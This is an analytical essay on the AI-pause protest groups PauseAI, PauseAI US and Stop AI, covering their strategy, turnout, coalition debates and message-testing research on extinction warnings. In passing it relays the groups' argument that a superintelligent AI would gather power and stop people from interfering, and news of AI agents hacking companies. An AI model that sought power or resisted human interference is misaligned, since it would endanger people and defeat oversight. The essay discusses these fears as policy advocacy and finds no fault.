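# Extinction warnings in the protests and outreach of PauseAI and Stop AI

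## The groups, their demands and their reasons for protesting

PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are protest groups that want governments to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. PauseAI is an international network that began in the Netherlands, PauseAI US is a separate American organisation, and Stop AI is a San Francisco group best known for blocking the doors of OpenAI. All three warn that AI could cause human extinction. PauseAI and PauseAI US ask for a pause under an international treaty, while Stop AI demands a permanent ban.

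The groups fear superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system share human values, and that a system with other goals would have reason to gather power and keep people from interfering. It might succeed because it would be better than people at planning, and everyone could die as a side effect. Chris, a 33-year-old marcher in London, gave much the same account in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026), an Albanian-language story from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, and admitted that it sounded like science fiction.

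Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a PauseAI press release (2026) that "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, but he named no survey. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that 10 per cent was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause. Miller does not expect extinction, however, because he thinks people will see the danger and stop.

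### Who runs the groups and what they want

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name echoes an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). For two years the organisation was mostly volunteers on a chat server, with a leadership team of about twenty people, only some of whom came to any given meeting. In December 2025 a small paid executive team took over. Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two years building PauseAI France without pay, became chief executive, and Meindertsma now sits on the board.

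Fournes and a colleague, Matilda da Rui, set out the group's strategy in a June 2026 fundraising post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They wrote that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, had groups in more than fifteen countries, and had enough money to last until October. They estimated that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI UK was still marching in November, so at least the British chapter continued past October. Chapters can fund themselves, as the French one does; it has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. Every chapter agrees to the same core values, public positions and code of conduct, and the central team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name.

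PauseAI's public demand is a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Da Rui and Fournes ultimately want a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, with ways to verify compliance and a standing body to enforce it. They do not want one country to pause alone. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and would back a better method if there were one, but they think a movement needs a single demand that people can rally around. The group also makes smaller requests. In February 2026 its marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say publicly that they would support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle.

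PauseAI's members say the group is not opposed to AI as such. When Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI supporters objected in the comments to the label "anti-AI". One of them wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", meaning that it opposes artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas. Transformer amended the article.

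That guide also mistakenly counted PauseAI US among PauseAI's local groups. Da Rui and Fournes describe it as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild-animal welfare, founded it and leads it from Berkeley. Its demand is close to PauseAI's. In *Holly Elmore*, a short Future of Life Institute profile, she writes of a treaty to pause frontier development until "representative oversight" exists and work can continue safely. In mid-2026 PauseAI US had three employees. One of them, the development director Alvaro Cuba, said its top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional offices in their home districts.

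PauseAI and PauseAI US differ most visibly in tone. PauseAI tries to look moderate and mainstream. At PauseAI US, Elmore tells individual employees of AI companies, in public and often by name, that their work is morally wrong. Cuba defended this practice in the comments under da Rui and Fournes' post, arguing that people who join these companies otherwise hear mostly praise. The exchange had begun when another commenter, who reported personal attacks from Elmore, wrote that nobody could judge PauseAI without also looking at PauseAI US. A third commenter doubted that any disclaimer would keep the two groups' reputations separate unless one of them changed its name. This seems right about the public, since few people who read about a protest will check which PauseAI organised it. Still, PauseAI has no control over what PauseAI US does, and donations to one do not fund the other.

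Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protest. PauseAI US has said it has not worked with Stop AI since. Neither founder still leads Stop AI, which says it removed both men in 2025. Valerie Sizemore was one of five co-leaders when Goldman spoke to her in April 2026. The group focuses on San Francisco and the headquarters of the frontier labs there.

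### Why PauseAI thinks politicians need a crowd

PauseAI argues that protest can make it politically possible for legislators who already believe AI is dangerous to act. Da Rui and Fournes give the hypothetical example of a member of the European Parliament who is convinced of the danger by an expert from ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators. She does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and start a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and her voters write to her about other things. If many of them had spent six months telling her that they care about AI and will remember it at the next election, she could risk acting on the same briefing. She would then have a constituency, an organised body of voters whom politicians can see and count.

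The post's real example is Saskia Bricmont, an MEP who came to PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. This is a single remark, retold by an organisation that was using it to raise money, and a politician loses nothing by asking for more public support. However, a volunteer in Australia described a similar experience in the comments under the post. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's staff, the staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls at the time showed that most people were worried about it. The volunteer concluded that being concerned about AI is different from contacting politicians about it.

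Fournes also compares politicians to fund managers, drawing on a former job in quantitative finance. Fund managers keep their clients when they lose money along with the rest of the market, but not when they lose it alone on an unusual bet. In this analogy, politicians who speak up early about AI are taking a risk alone, and a visible movement lets them share it.

Some evidence, including some in the same post, suggests that politicians can be persuaded without a large constituency. About sixty British policymakers signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Hassabis in 2025, when the group's protests drew a few dozen people. The maths teacher who co-founded PauseAI Australia reports that writing to politicians, alone and with no connections, slowly changes their thinking. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that the international moratorium on human cloning came about without a strong constituency behind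 it. They reply that companies and governments have such strong incentives to press on with AI that only a constituency can counter them. That reply is plausible. Politicians may be willing to sign a letter without a constituency behind them, but badly need one to vote for a law that costs a rich industry money.

A pause, on their account, has five preconditions:

1. a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding;
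2. agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is responsible;
3. enough political will in several major governments that staying out looks unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework ready for use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works on the first, third and fifth items and leaves the rest to scientists and policy organisations. The last item comes from Mark and Paul Engler, writers on protest who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when a shock brings far more people into a movement than it normally has. PauseAI's main stated reason for building chapters now is that only a movement that already exists can make use of such a moment.

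A commenter under the post relayed an objection to this approach from a private group chat. The concern was that a well-funded industry could capture the political will a mass movement builds, so that the eventual rules entrench the leading AI companies, and that quiet diplomacy would be harder to hijack. PauseAI answered that a single clear demand is difficult to water down unnoticed, and that trained members in structured chapters are harder to fool than a loose crowd. Another commenter replied, perhaps more convincingly, that capture threatens any attempt at regulation, whoever asked for it, so the objection shows at most that campaigners should watch for it.

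### Moyer's four roles

Da Rui and Fournes explain where protest fits using a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist. Moyer argued that movements need people in four roles to last, and stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. *Citizens* understand the problem and treat worry about it as normal; PauseAI puts scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton in this role, along with people who explain AI risk to the public. *Change agents* organise citizens into groups and coalitions and win over the majority. *Reformers* work inside institutions and draft policy, as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. *Rebels* use opposition and defiance to force an issue onto the agenda from outside.

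PauseAI calls itself a change agent, though most people would take it for a rebel because it holds protests. In da Rui and Fournes's scheme, the rebels are groups that build on general anti-AI feeling. PauseAI means its protests as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency", with a proposed solution attached, and not as defiance. If the public mistook a change agent for a rebel, the group would lose its credibility and make it harder for ordinary citizens to admit that they are worried. Da Rui and Fournes write that parts of the industry already try to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

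Da Rui and Fournes grant that Moyer's scheme is a rule of thumb. PauseAI also cannot assign its own role, because legislators who see a march draw their own conclusions about it. How serious the crowd looks depends partly on its commitment, which da Rui and Fournes take from the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of what makes politicians notice a movement (the others are worthiness, unity and numbers). They argue that letters to representatives count because each writer has taken time out of a busy life. That argument is weaker for emails sent with Activoice, PauseAI's tool for sending a personalised email in under a minute, which show less commitment than spending a Saturday marching.

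### How many people came

A march that exists to show numbers depends on them, and PauseAI's have grown from almost nothing:

- In May 2023 a handful of people, by da Rui and Fournes' account, held PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- Later that year the first PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, consisted of Miller and its organiser, Alistair Stewart.
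- In summer 2025 a few dozen people protested at Google DeepMind in London.
- On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, by PauseAI's own count, in a protest that it organised jointly with other groups.
- On 21 November 2026 PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC to Downing Street. Reports of the turnout run from "hundreds" to about 1,000.

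The higher figure for the November march, "around 1,000", comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article about a different march two weeks later, which gives no source for the count. The lower figure has better support. The day after the march, Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of people, with placards calling AI the stupidest way to die. Two days later, the agency's Albanian service, which had interviewed marchers, also reported hundreds. Neither story includes a count from police or organisers. "Hundreds" is the safer description, though it does not rule out a number close to 1,000.

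Headcounts in this field are often imprecise. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer with the climate group recalls marching with "thousands" of others in February, but the organisers counted a little over 300 that day. Organisers have an incentive to overstate turnout, so their lower figure is more credible.

Miller describes the growth as an exponential curve that mimics the progress of AI. Attendance rose at least fivefold in the roughly eight months from summer 2025 to February 2026. Over the next nine months it rose a little more than threefold if 1,000 people came in November, but the increase may have been much smaller. The comparison is slightly unfair to PauseAI because it shared the February march with partners.

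Sign-ups have grown faster than march attendance. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies. Very few of them can have been at Downing Street two months later. Spread evenly over Britain's 650 parliamentary seats, even 1,000 marchers would be fewer than two per MP, while the September recruits would be thirty or more if most of them live in Britain.

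## Whether to lead with extinction or with broader harms

PauseAI's leaders fear extinction above all, but many of the people they hope to recruit worry more about their jobs, their children or a data centre planned nearby. Some campaigners want to open with extinction anyway, while others think they should start with harms that people can already see and build from there towards control of frontier AI. Holly Elmore would welcome anyone who wants a pause, whatever their reason.

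### The case for extinction first

Nate Soares (2025) makes the general argument for speaking plainly in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who sound ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone teach others to find the belief shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to say what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

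In the discussion under the post, Soares listed the drawbacks of campaigning on a milder worry than the one that motivates the campaigners. The milder worry is often no more persuasive, and it takes up time they could have spent on the real one. It can confuse listeners or make them suspect manipulation. It can also alienate people who agree about extinction but disagree about, say, how to regulate chatbots. These arguments don't require campaigners to be certain of extinction. One commenter who agreed with Soares about tone rejected the claim that everyone will die, and suggested saying with equal confidence that the threat is real and that society is doing too little about it.

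Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors, partly because people who expected to die would not ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto is consistent with both explanations.

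His better evidence is the book's reception. He and his co-author asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and a retired general reading a book is a very different audience from a stranger who has just been given a leaflet.

In a comment under Soares's post, a campaigner who had spent about a year at PauseAI described trying to reach that second audience. The campaigner had at first expected people who joined over other harms to come to worry about extinction later, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Several media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner could not explain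 these failures, but concluded that success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction anyway, and now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does.

That still lets campaigners use current events, provided they tie them back to extinction. The campaigner's example was the protest outside Google DeepMind's London office, which PauseAI dates to June 2025. Protesters complained that DeepMind had broken safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. The campaigner doubted that keeping those commitments would decide whether humanity survives, but thought the breach was indisputable and recent. Protesters gave extinction as the reason to care in their placards, their speeches and a comic sketch.

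The grievance also gave politicians something modest to sign, an open letter to Demis Hassabis that followed in August. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the British chapter's review of its work, notes that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but gave it pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. Google may have had other reasons for the change. Even so, this is the most useful model in the case for leading with extinction, because it gives people an achievable request without hiding the larger fear.

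The artists' group is much weaker evidence. Posts in large Facebook groups often go unnoticed, and PauseAI did not try an extinction message on the same people. Its later jobs campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", has done better. Da Rui and Fournes report that in France it brought in six partner organisations, more than seventy testimonies and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, and that *Le Monde* relayed its survey. So people do respond to PauseAI on other subjects, at least when it has partners and staff to organise them. Da Rui and Fournes call the campaign an entry point to a conversation about extinction, but they don't say how many people went on to have that conversation.

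### One demand, many reasons

Elmore accepts supporters who are not worried about extinction. A prospective supporter once told her that extinction and an imminent singularity seemed very unlikely, but that misinformation, plagiarism, job loss and AI's harm to the climate were real worries, and asked how she planned to appeal to people like that. Elmore answered that PauseAI US is a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have". She listed artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want control over their digital likenesses, diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. Her own main fear is extinction, as it is for most of the leadership, and she also worries about the welfare of AI systems that might turn out to be sentient.

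She argues that nobody can predict everything that might go wrong with AI, and that a pause is one of the few measures that help against most of it. People who fear extinction and people who fear deepfakes therefore have no reason to compete over which problem comes first, because both benefit if companies stop building more powerful models that nobody yet understands.

This argument is about whom to admit, and it does not require Elmore to soften what she says. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, she complains of a "serious courage problem" in the effective altruism movement, including squeamishness about describing AI danger in terms people can understand. She and Soares agree on this. Artists can join PauseAI US because of copyright concerns, while Elmore, its founder, still says that her greatest fear is extinction.

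A pause does less for some members of the coalition than for others. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview on the podcast The Inside View, Elmore defined a pause as an indefinite global halt to developing AI more advanced than what already exists. That would keep future models from taking more jobs, but the image generators that artists object to and the tools that make deepfakes would stay online. Most of these harms also have less drastic remedies. A government could make companies pay artists for their work, or require a data centre to recycle its water, without restricting frontier training. Some of Elmore's coalition might reasonably accept such measures and stop campaigning, even though people who fear extinction would have gained almost nothing.

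A critic of PauseAI's coalition politics similarly warned on the same forum that, with so many AI policies possible, a coalition of environmentalists, copyright lobbyists and others might settle on one that has little to do with extinction, such as rules for image generators, or one that concentrates AI in the largest companies. Elmore guards against this by making a pause the single demand, which works as long as her allies think a pause is worth holding out for.

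### Broader harms first

In the summer of 2026, a founder of technology companies who was new to AI safety made the fullest case for leading with harms other than extinction. The founder takes extinction seriously but thinks it is the wrong opening for anyone who wants the public to act, citing a British message test in which it moved people least. The founder argues that people organise against harms close to home that they think they can stop. By the founder's count, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose data centres, and they held up over $156 billion of construction in 2025. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended a project, while PauseAI's London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people.

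That last comparison is unfair because a signature shows much less commitment than a march. PauseAI's petition for the India AI summit that month collected thousands of signatures, though it could draw on fourteen countries. The town's victory is the stronger point. A council can refuse planning permission for a building, and residents can see that it has, whereas nobody in Pennsylvania can vote on whether to train the next frontier model.

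The founder does not want to drop the extinction argument. ControlAI, with a team of three, used it to win public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. The founder proposes talking about extinction to legislators and concrete harms to voters, and letting experts turn the resulting pressure into workable rules. A reader who thinks extinction risk is "massively overblown" replied that this was the only sort of movement worth joining, because warnings of extinction help AI companies advertise their products. Every campaign that leads with extinction will lose some people who share this view.

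The proposal needs a way to get from the local harm to frontier AI, and the founder's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017, and her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Coverage first focused on children and social media. After a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, attention moved to how companies design their platforms. The Act that Parliament passed in 2023 went well beyond the original case, with duties for platforms, age checks and a regulator, Ofcom, that can extend its codes without new legislation. The government has since moved to cover AI chatbots and require faster removal of intimate images. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament refused. The founder attributes the law's survival to the public's attachment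 to child safety.

The example supports part of the argument. An upsetting and specific harm can lead a government to create a regulator, which can then acquire powers that nobody asked for at the start. Independent testing and compulsory incident reports would help protect children from chatbots and help a government monitor frontier companies. If Britain ever signed a pause treaty, it would need an agency that could tell whether companies were complying.

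It does not carry over well to the pause. The Act widened in fairly small steps, each giving companies more duties while they kept running their services. A pause would forbid companies to build their next product, and no series of added safety duties leads naturally to that. The additions also stayed close to the original concern, harm to people online. Britain could pass the Act alone, whereas PauseAI wants a treaty that binds the United States and China.

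Timing is also a problem. Six years passed between Molly Russell's death and the Act, and Ofcom did not begin to enforce the main duties until 2025, whereas Da Rui and Fournes think their movement needs to reach critical mass in two or three years. The founder admits that nobody has shown that campaigning on a narrow harm can lead to control of frontier AI, but argues that safer products for children would be worth having anyway. That is true and a reason to campaign for child safety, but someone whose aim is to prevent extinction would need more evidence before relying on such a campaign.

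### The London march

The February march in London brought the two sides together. PauseAI's main partner was Pull the Plug, a British group founded a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug campaigns mostly on present harms and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Lurken told Transformer, for its article *Scream if you want to move slower!*, that both sides had good points and there was no need to choose between them.

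Before the march, Miller wrote that most people in AI safety like the idea of a broad coalition until they have to work with groups that do not emphasise extinction. He found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere, but kept PauseAI UK's brand, sign-up page and demands separate to keep its message focused on the risks of future AI.

Outside DeepMind, Maxime Fournes told the crowd that their concerns ranged from safety and labour to art and human dignity, but that they had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, their data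 and their children.

The marchers' own concerns were just as mixed. Transformer found that many of them raised data centres and water use, and an environmental charity, Global Action Plan, supported the march. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because AI was copying their work, so artists did attend an event that PauseAI helped to organise, despite what had gone wrong on Facebook. A musician proposed licensing legitimate uses of AI instead of banning it, which would not meet PauseAI's demand. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was worried about extinction.

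At least one marcher felt that extinction got lost among the broader complaints. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. He liked Fournes's speech and the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!", but not "Stop the slop!" or a chant telling technology bosses to get back in the basement. He felt that his attendance had supported a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, and would probably not attend another march that PauseAI ran jointly with a group he disliked. A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied under his post that the crowd had grown without much harm to the message, and that journalists and the public mattered more than readers of a rationalist forum.

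It is hard to say how many of the marchers supported PauseAI and how many supported Pull the Plug. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that the two groups had equal numbers, which would mean about 150 PauseAI supporters in a crowd of 300. Another attendee guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one, which would mean about 75. About half the placards carried PauseAI's colours, but the organisers had handed those out.

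Afterwards Pull the Plug ran an assembly in which people discussed their fears around tables. It was a small test of whether people with other worries come round to PauseAI's position. Da Rui and Fournes say that attendees who had come about current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A marcher who attended disagreed in the comments, saying that nobody changed their mind. By that account, each table listed its concerns and somebody read out a combined list, which included extinction because several people had arrived already worried about it. The organisers had agreed before the march to ask for a pause. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* also describes a long list, with extinction at the top. Both of these accounts come from attendees who weren't raising money, which makes them more credible on this than da Rui and Fournes's fundraising post. The assembly therefore doesn't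 support the idea that concern about present harms leads people to worry about extinction.

### The Freeze AI walkout

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, organized the American event that looks most like Elmore's coalition. It launched in August 2026 and called a national walkout for 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, among them the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch. The list also includes Stop the AI Race, a protest group focused on the frontier companies, but not PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI.

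Irreplaceable demanded a freeze on AI development. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the protesters wanted to give the public and Congress time to set limits on how companies develop and use AI. A freeze by Congress alone would be the one-country pause that PauseAI opposes, but Irreplaceable's model is the nuclear freeze campaign of 1982, which asked both superpowers to stop.

Irreplaceable put extinction first in its appeal, despite the makeup of its coalition. Its web page quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thinks it might kill everyone. The page then turns to stolen work, lost jobs, the climate and surveillance. Quoting the AI companies' own employees is clever, because it means a nurses' union does not have to vouch for a prediction about superintelligence.

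The extinction warning was less visible at street protests. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. The two signs it quoted read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

### PauseAI's worry about drift

Da Rui and Fournes want a "drift-proof movement focused squarely on catastrophic AI risk". They worry that newcomers could pull PauseAI away from its purpose, and they rely on approved messages, training, and rules that bind every chapter to prevent this. Their other worry is that the public could come to see PauseAI as hostile to technology in general, so they prescribe "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They also want a broad movement that appeals across mainstream politics, because a narrow one could not grow fast enough.

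The London march was consistent with the first safeguard, since PauseAI kept its own demands and the march as a whole officially asked for a pause. It is much harder to reconcile with non-association, because PauseAI shared a platform with speakers whose subject was corporate power, in a crowd chanting about slop. A passer-by would have seen a single protest. In practice, PauseAI seems to follow a looser rule, marching beside people with other grievances if the march asks for a pause. That rule is defensible, and da Rui and Fournes would do better to state it than to promise a distance that PauseAI did not keep at its largest event.

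The British chapter takes a similar line on recruitment. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes job losses and autonomous weapons as a "good stepping stone" towards extinction, and treats the group's name as protection against watering down its demands. The name does protect the demand for a pause, but not extinction as the reason for it, since a PauseAI full of people worried about their jobs would still be called PauseAI. One of the London marchers already saw signs of this, complaining in the comments under da Rui and Fournes' post that a PauseAI speaker had not mentioned extinction at all and that the group's appeals to British MPs often left it out.

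The Australian chapter has the same mix of members but handles it differently. Its co-founder, the maths teacher, estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The chapter accepts them but keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. When someone raises data centres, it sticks to the facts and steers the conversation back to extinction. This approach fits PauseAI's stated aim better than the London march did, although the only evidence that it works is the account of one of the chapter's directors.

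## What message tests show about extinction warnings

Campaigners who prefer to open with broader harms can cite two large message tests, one American and one British, in which extinction came last. But in other experiments, extinction warnings raised people's concern or became more believable after people heard about a real incident. Most of these researchers asked people how worried they were or what they might do, and few recorded what people actually did.

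### Ranking eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of fifteen questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

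The simplest way to score such choices is to count how often people picked a message as best and subtract how often they picked it as worst. Suppose that 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Mental health | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Extinction | 20 | 50 | −30 |

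Extinction ranks last in the table, even though twice as many people chose it as the best message as chose mental health. The scores have to add up to zero, so one message's score can rise only if another's falls. The table could look the same whether all four messages made people much more willing to sign a petition or none of them did.

In the real survey, jobs had the highest average score and children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly, inequality and mental health scored low, and existential risk scored lowest. Each theme had only three messages, so a single one could shift the average. One line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme, which would otherwise have averaged zero. The abstract's claim that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics" is also overstated. In the paper's breakdown, existential risk came fourth of six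 among people aged 18 to 24, and second-worst in some other groups.

A larger problem is that respondents were predicting what would move them, and people can be wrong about this. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said gentle and polite climate messages would motivate them, but in a trial on 350,000 people, urgent messages that told them what to do worked better. Frightening messages about AI might also work better than people expect, although a climate trial can't establish that.

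Jobs may be a weaker theme than their first-place ranking suggests. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who showed people forecasts that AI would transform the economy at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people only slightly more worried and did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Similarly, in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the threat as a reason for political action.

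The authors work for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. Such organisations have an interest in finding that the choice of message matters, but no obvious reason to play down extinction, which the authors consider a real danger.

### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction warnings fail:

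- **Mortality avoidance.** Reminders of death make people anxious, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. Psychologists call this terror management theory.
- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate how fast something grows when each step builds on the last. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own improvement therefore feels unrealistic.
- **The self-reference effect.** People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest reference points are films such as *The Terminator*.

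The authors took these ideas from research on other subjects and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Mortality avoidance explains their results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The story they consider most affecting, a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, is also about death.

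The self-reference effect fits better. The paper uses it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, could influence the public when AI warnings have not: viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. But people can worry about things that don't affect them personally. In an American survey by Clearer Thinking, average concern about AI's effects on society was about half a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than concern about its effects on the respondents themselves. People may still need a personal stake before they act.

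If the problem is that extinction seems distant from ordinary life, campaigners could try to make it less abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI more than statistics did. This approach probably has limits, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

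### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran its trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the Lab reports that it tested eleven arguments about AI. The environmental argument increased people's willingness to act the most, job loss came much lower, and extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), by a technology founder who wants campaigners to open with broader harms, gives scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction.

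The top message scored exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab scaled its index to the best message. Extinction's 14 is therefore probably a relative score, not the percentage of people willing to act. If so, and if zero means no effect, the extinction message was about a seventh as effective as the environmental one. For example, if the environmental message made seven more people in every hundred willing to act, the extinction message would add one. If the index instead stretches a narrow range of results across the scale, the real gap could be smaller. Extinction came last, but its score doesn't show how weak its effect was.

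The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which makes it stronger evidence than the American survey. More than a quarter of the participants had signed by the end. That total combines readers of all the arguments, so it doesn't show which harm led to the most signatures. In its funding appeal on Manifund, the Lab planned to show different harms to different people. If it kept to that design, each of the eleven arguments had roughly 300 readers. With about a quarter of people signing, the rates for two groups could differ by as much as seven percentage points by chance alone.

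The American survey had no environmental theme, so jobs might not have ranked first there either if it had included one. Environmental complaints also have an obvious local target in data centres. ZNetwork cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53 per cent opposed a nuclear power plant.

In its article on the February march, Transformer reported new research from the Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. The Lab also says that job loss is the harm people mention most often without prompting. Yet people are readiest to act over the environment, so campaigners who choose their message by what alarms people may choose badly. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, but this may be partly because people already inclined to act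 were also angrier.

The Lab's results suit one of its funders. The Climate Emergency Fund, which appears in the Lab's list on Manifund, has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the ZNetwork article includes an appeal to other funders to support the same cause. The funder's interest is a reason to look at the signatures for each harm before building a campaign on the ranking, but it doesn't discredit the trial. The founder describes the trial as randomised and pre-registered, meaning that the Lab committed to a plan in advance.

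Testing messages in this way also invites criticism. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng attacks organisations that survey people to find out what will turn them against AI, citing what appears to be the Lab's trial. Ng thinks the extinction argument is wrong and has largely failed, but he respects the honesty of people who sincerely make it. His criticism resembles Soares's warning that campaigning on a substitute worry can look like manipulation. If PauseAI switched to water use because it scored 100, critics like Ng could fairly object.

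### Warnings that raised concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes their experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The texts about catastrophic threats raised fears of catastrophe without lowering concern about present problems. According to the University of Zurich, bias and job losses still worried people considerably more than catastrophe did.

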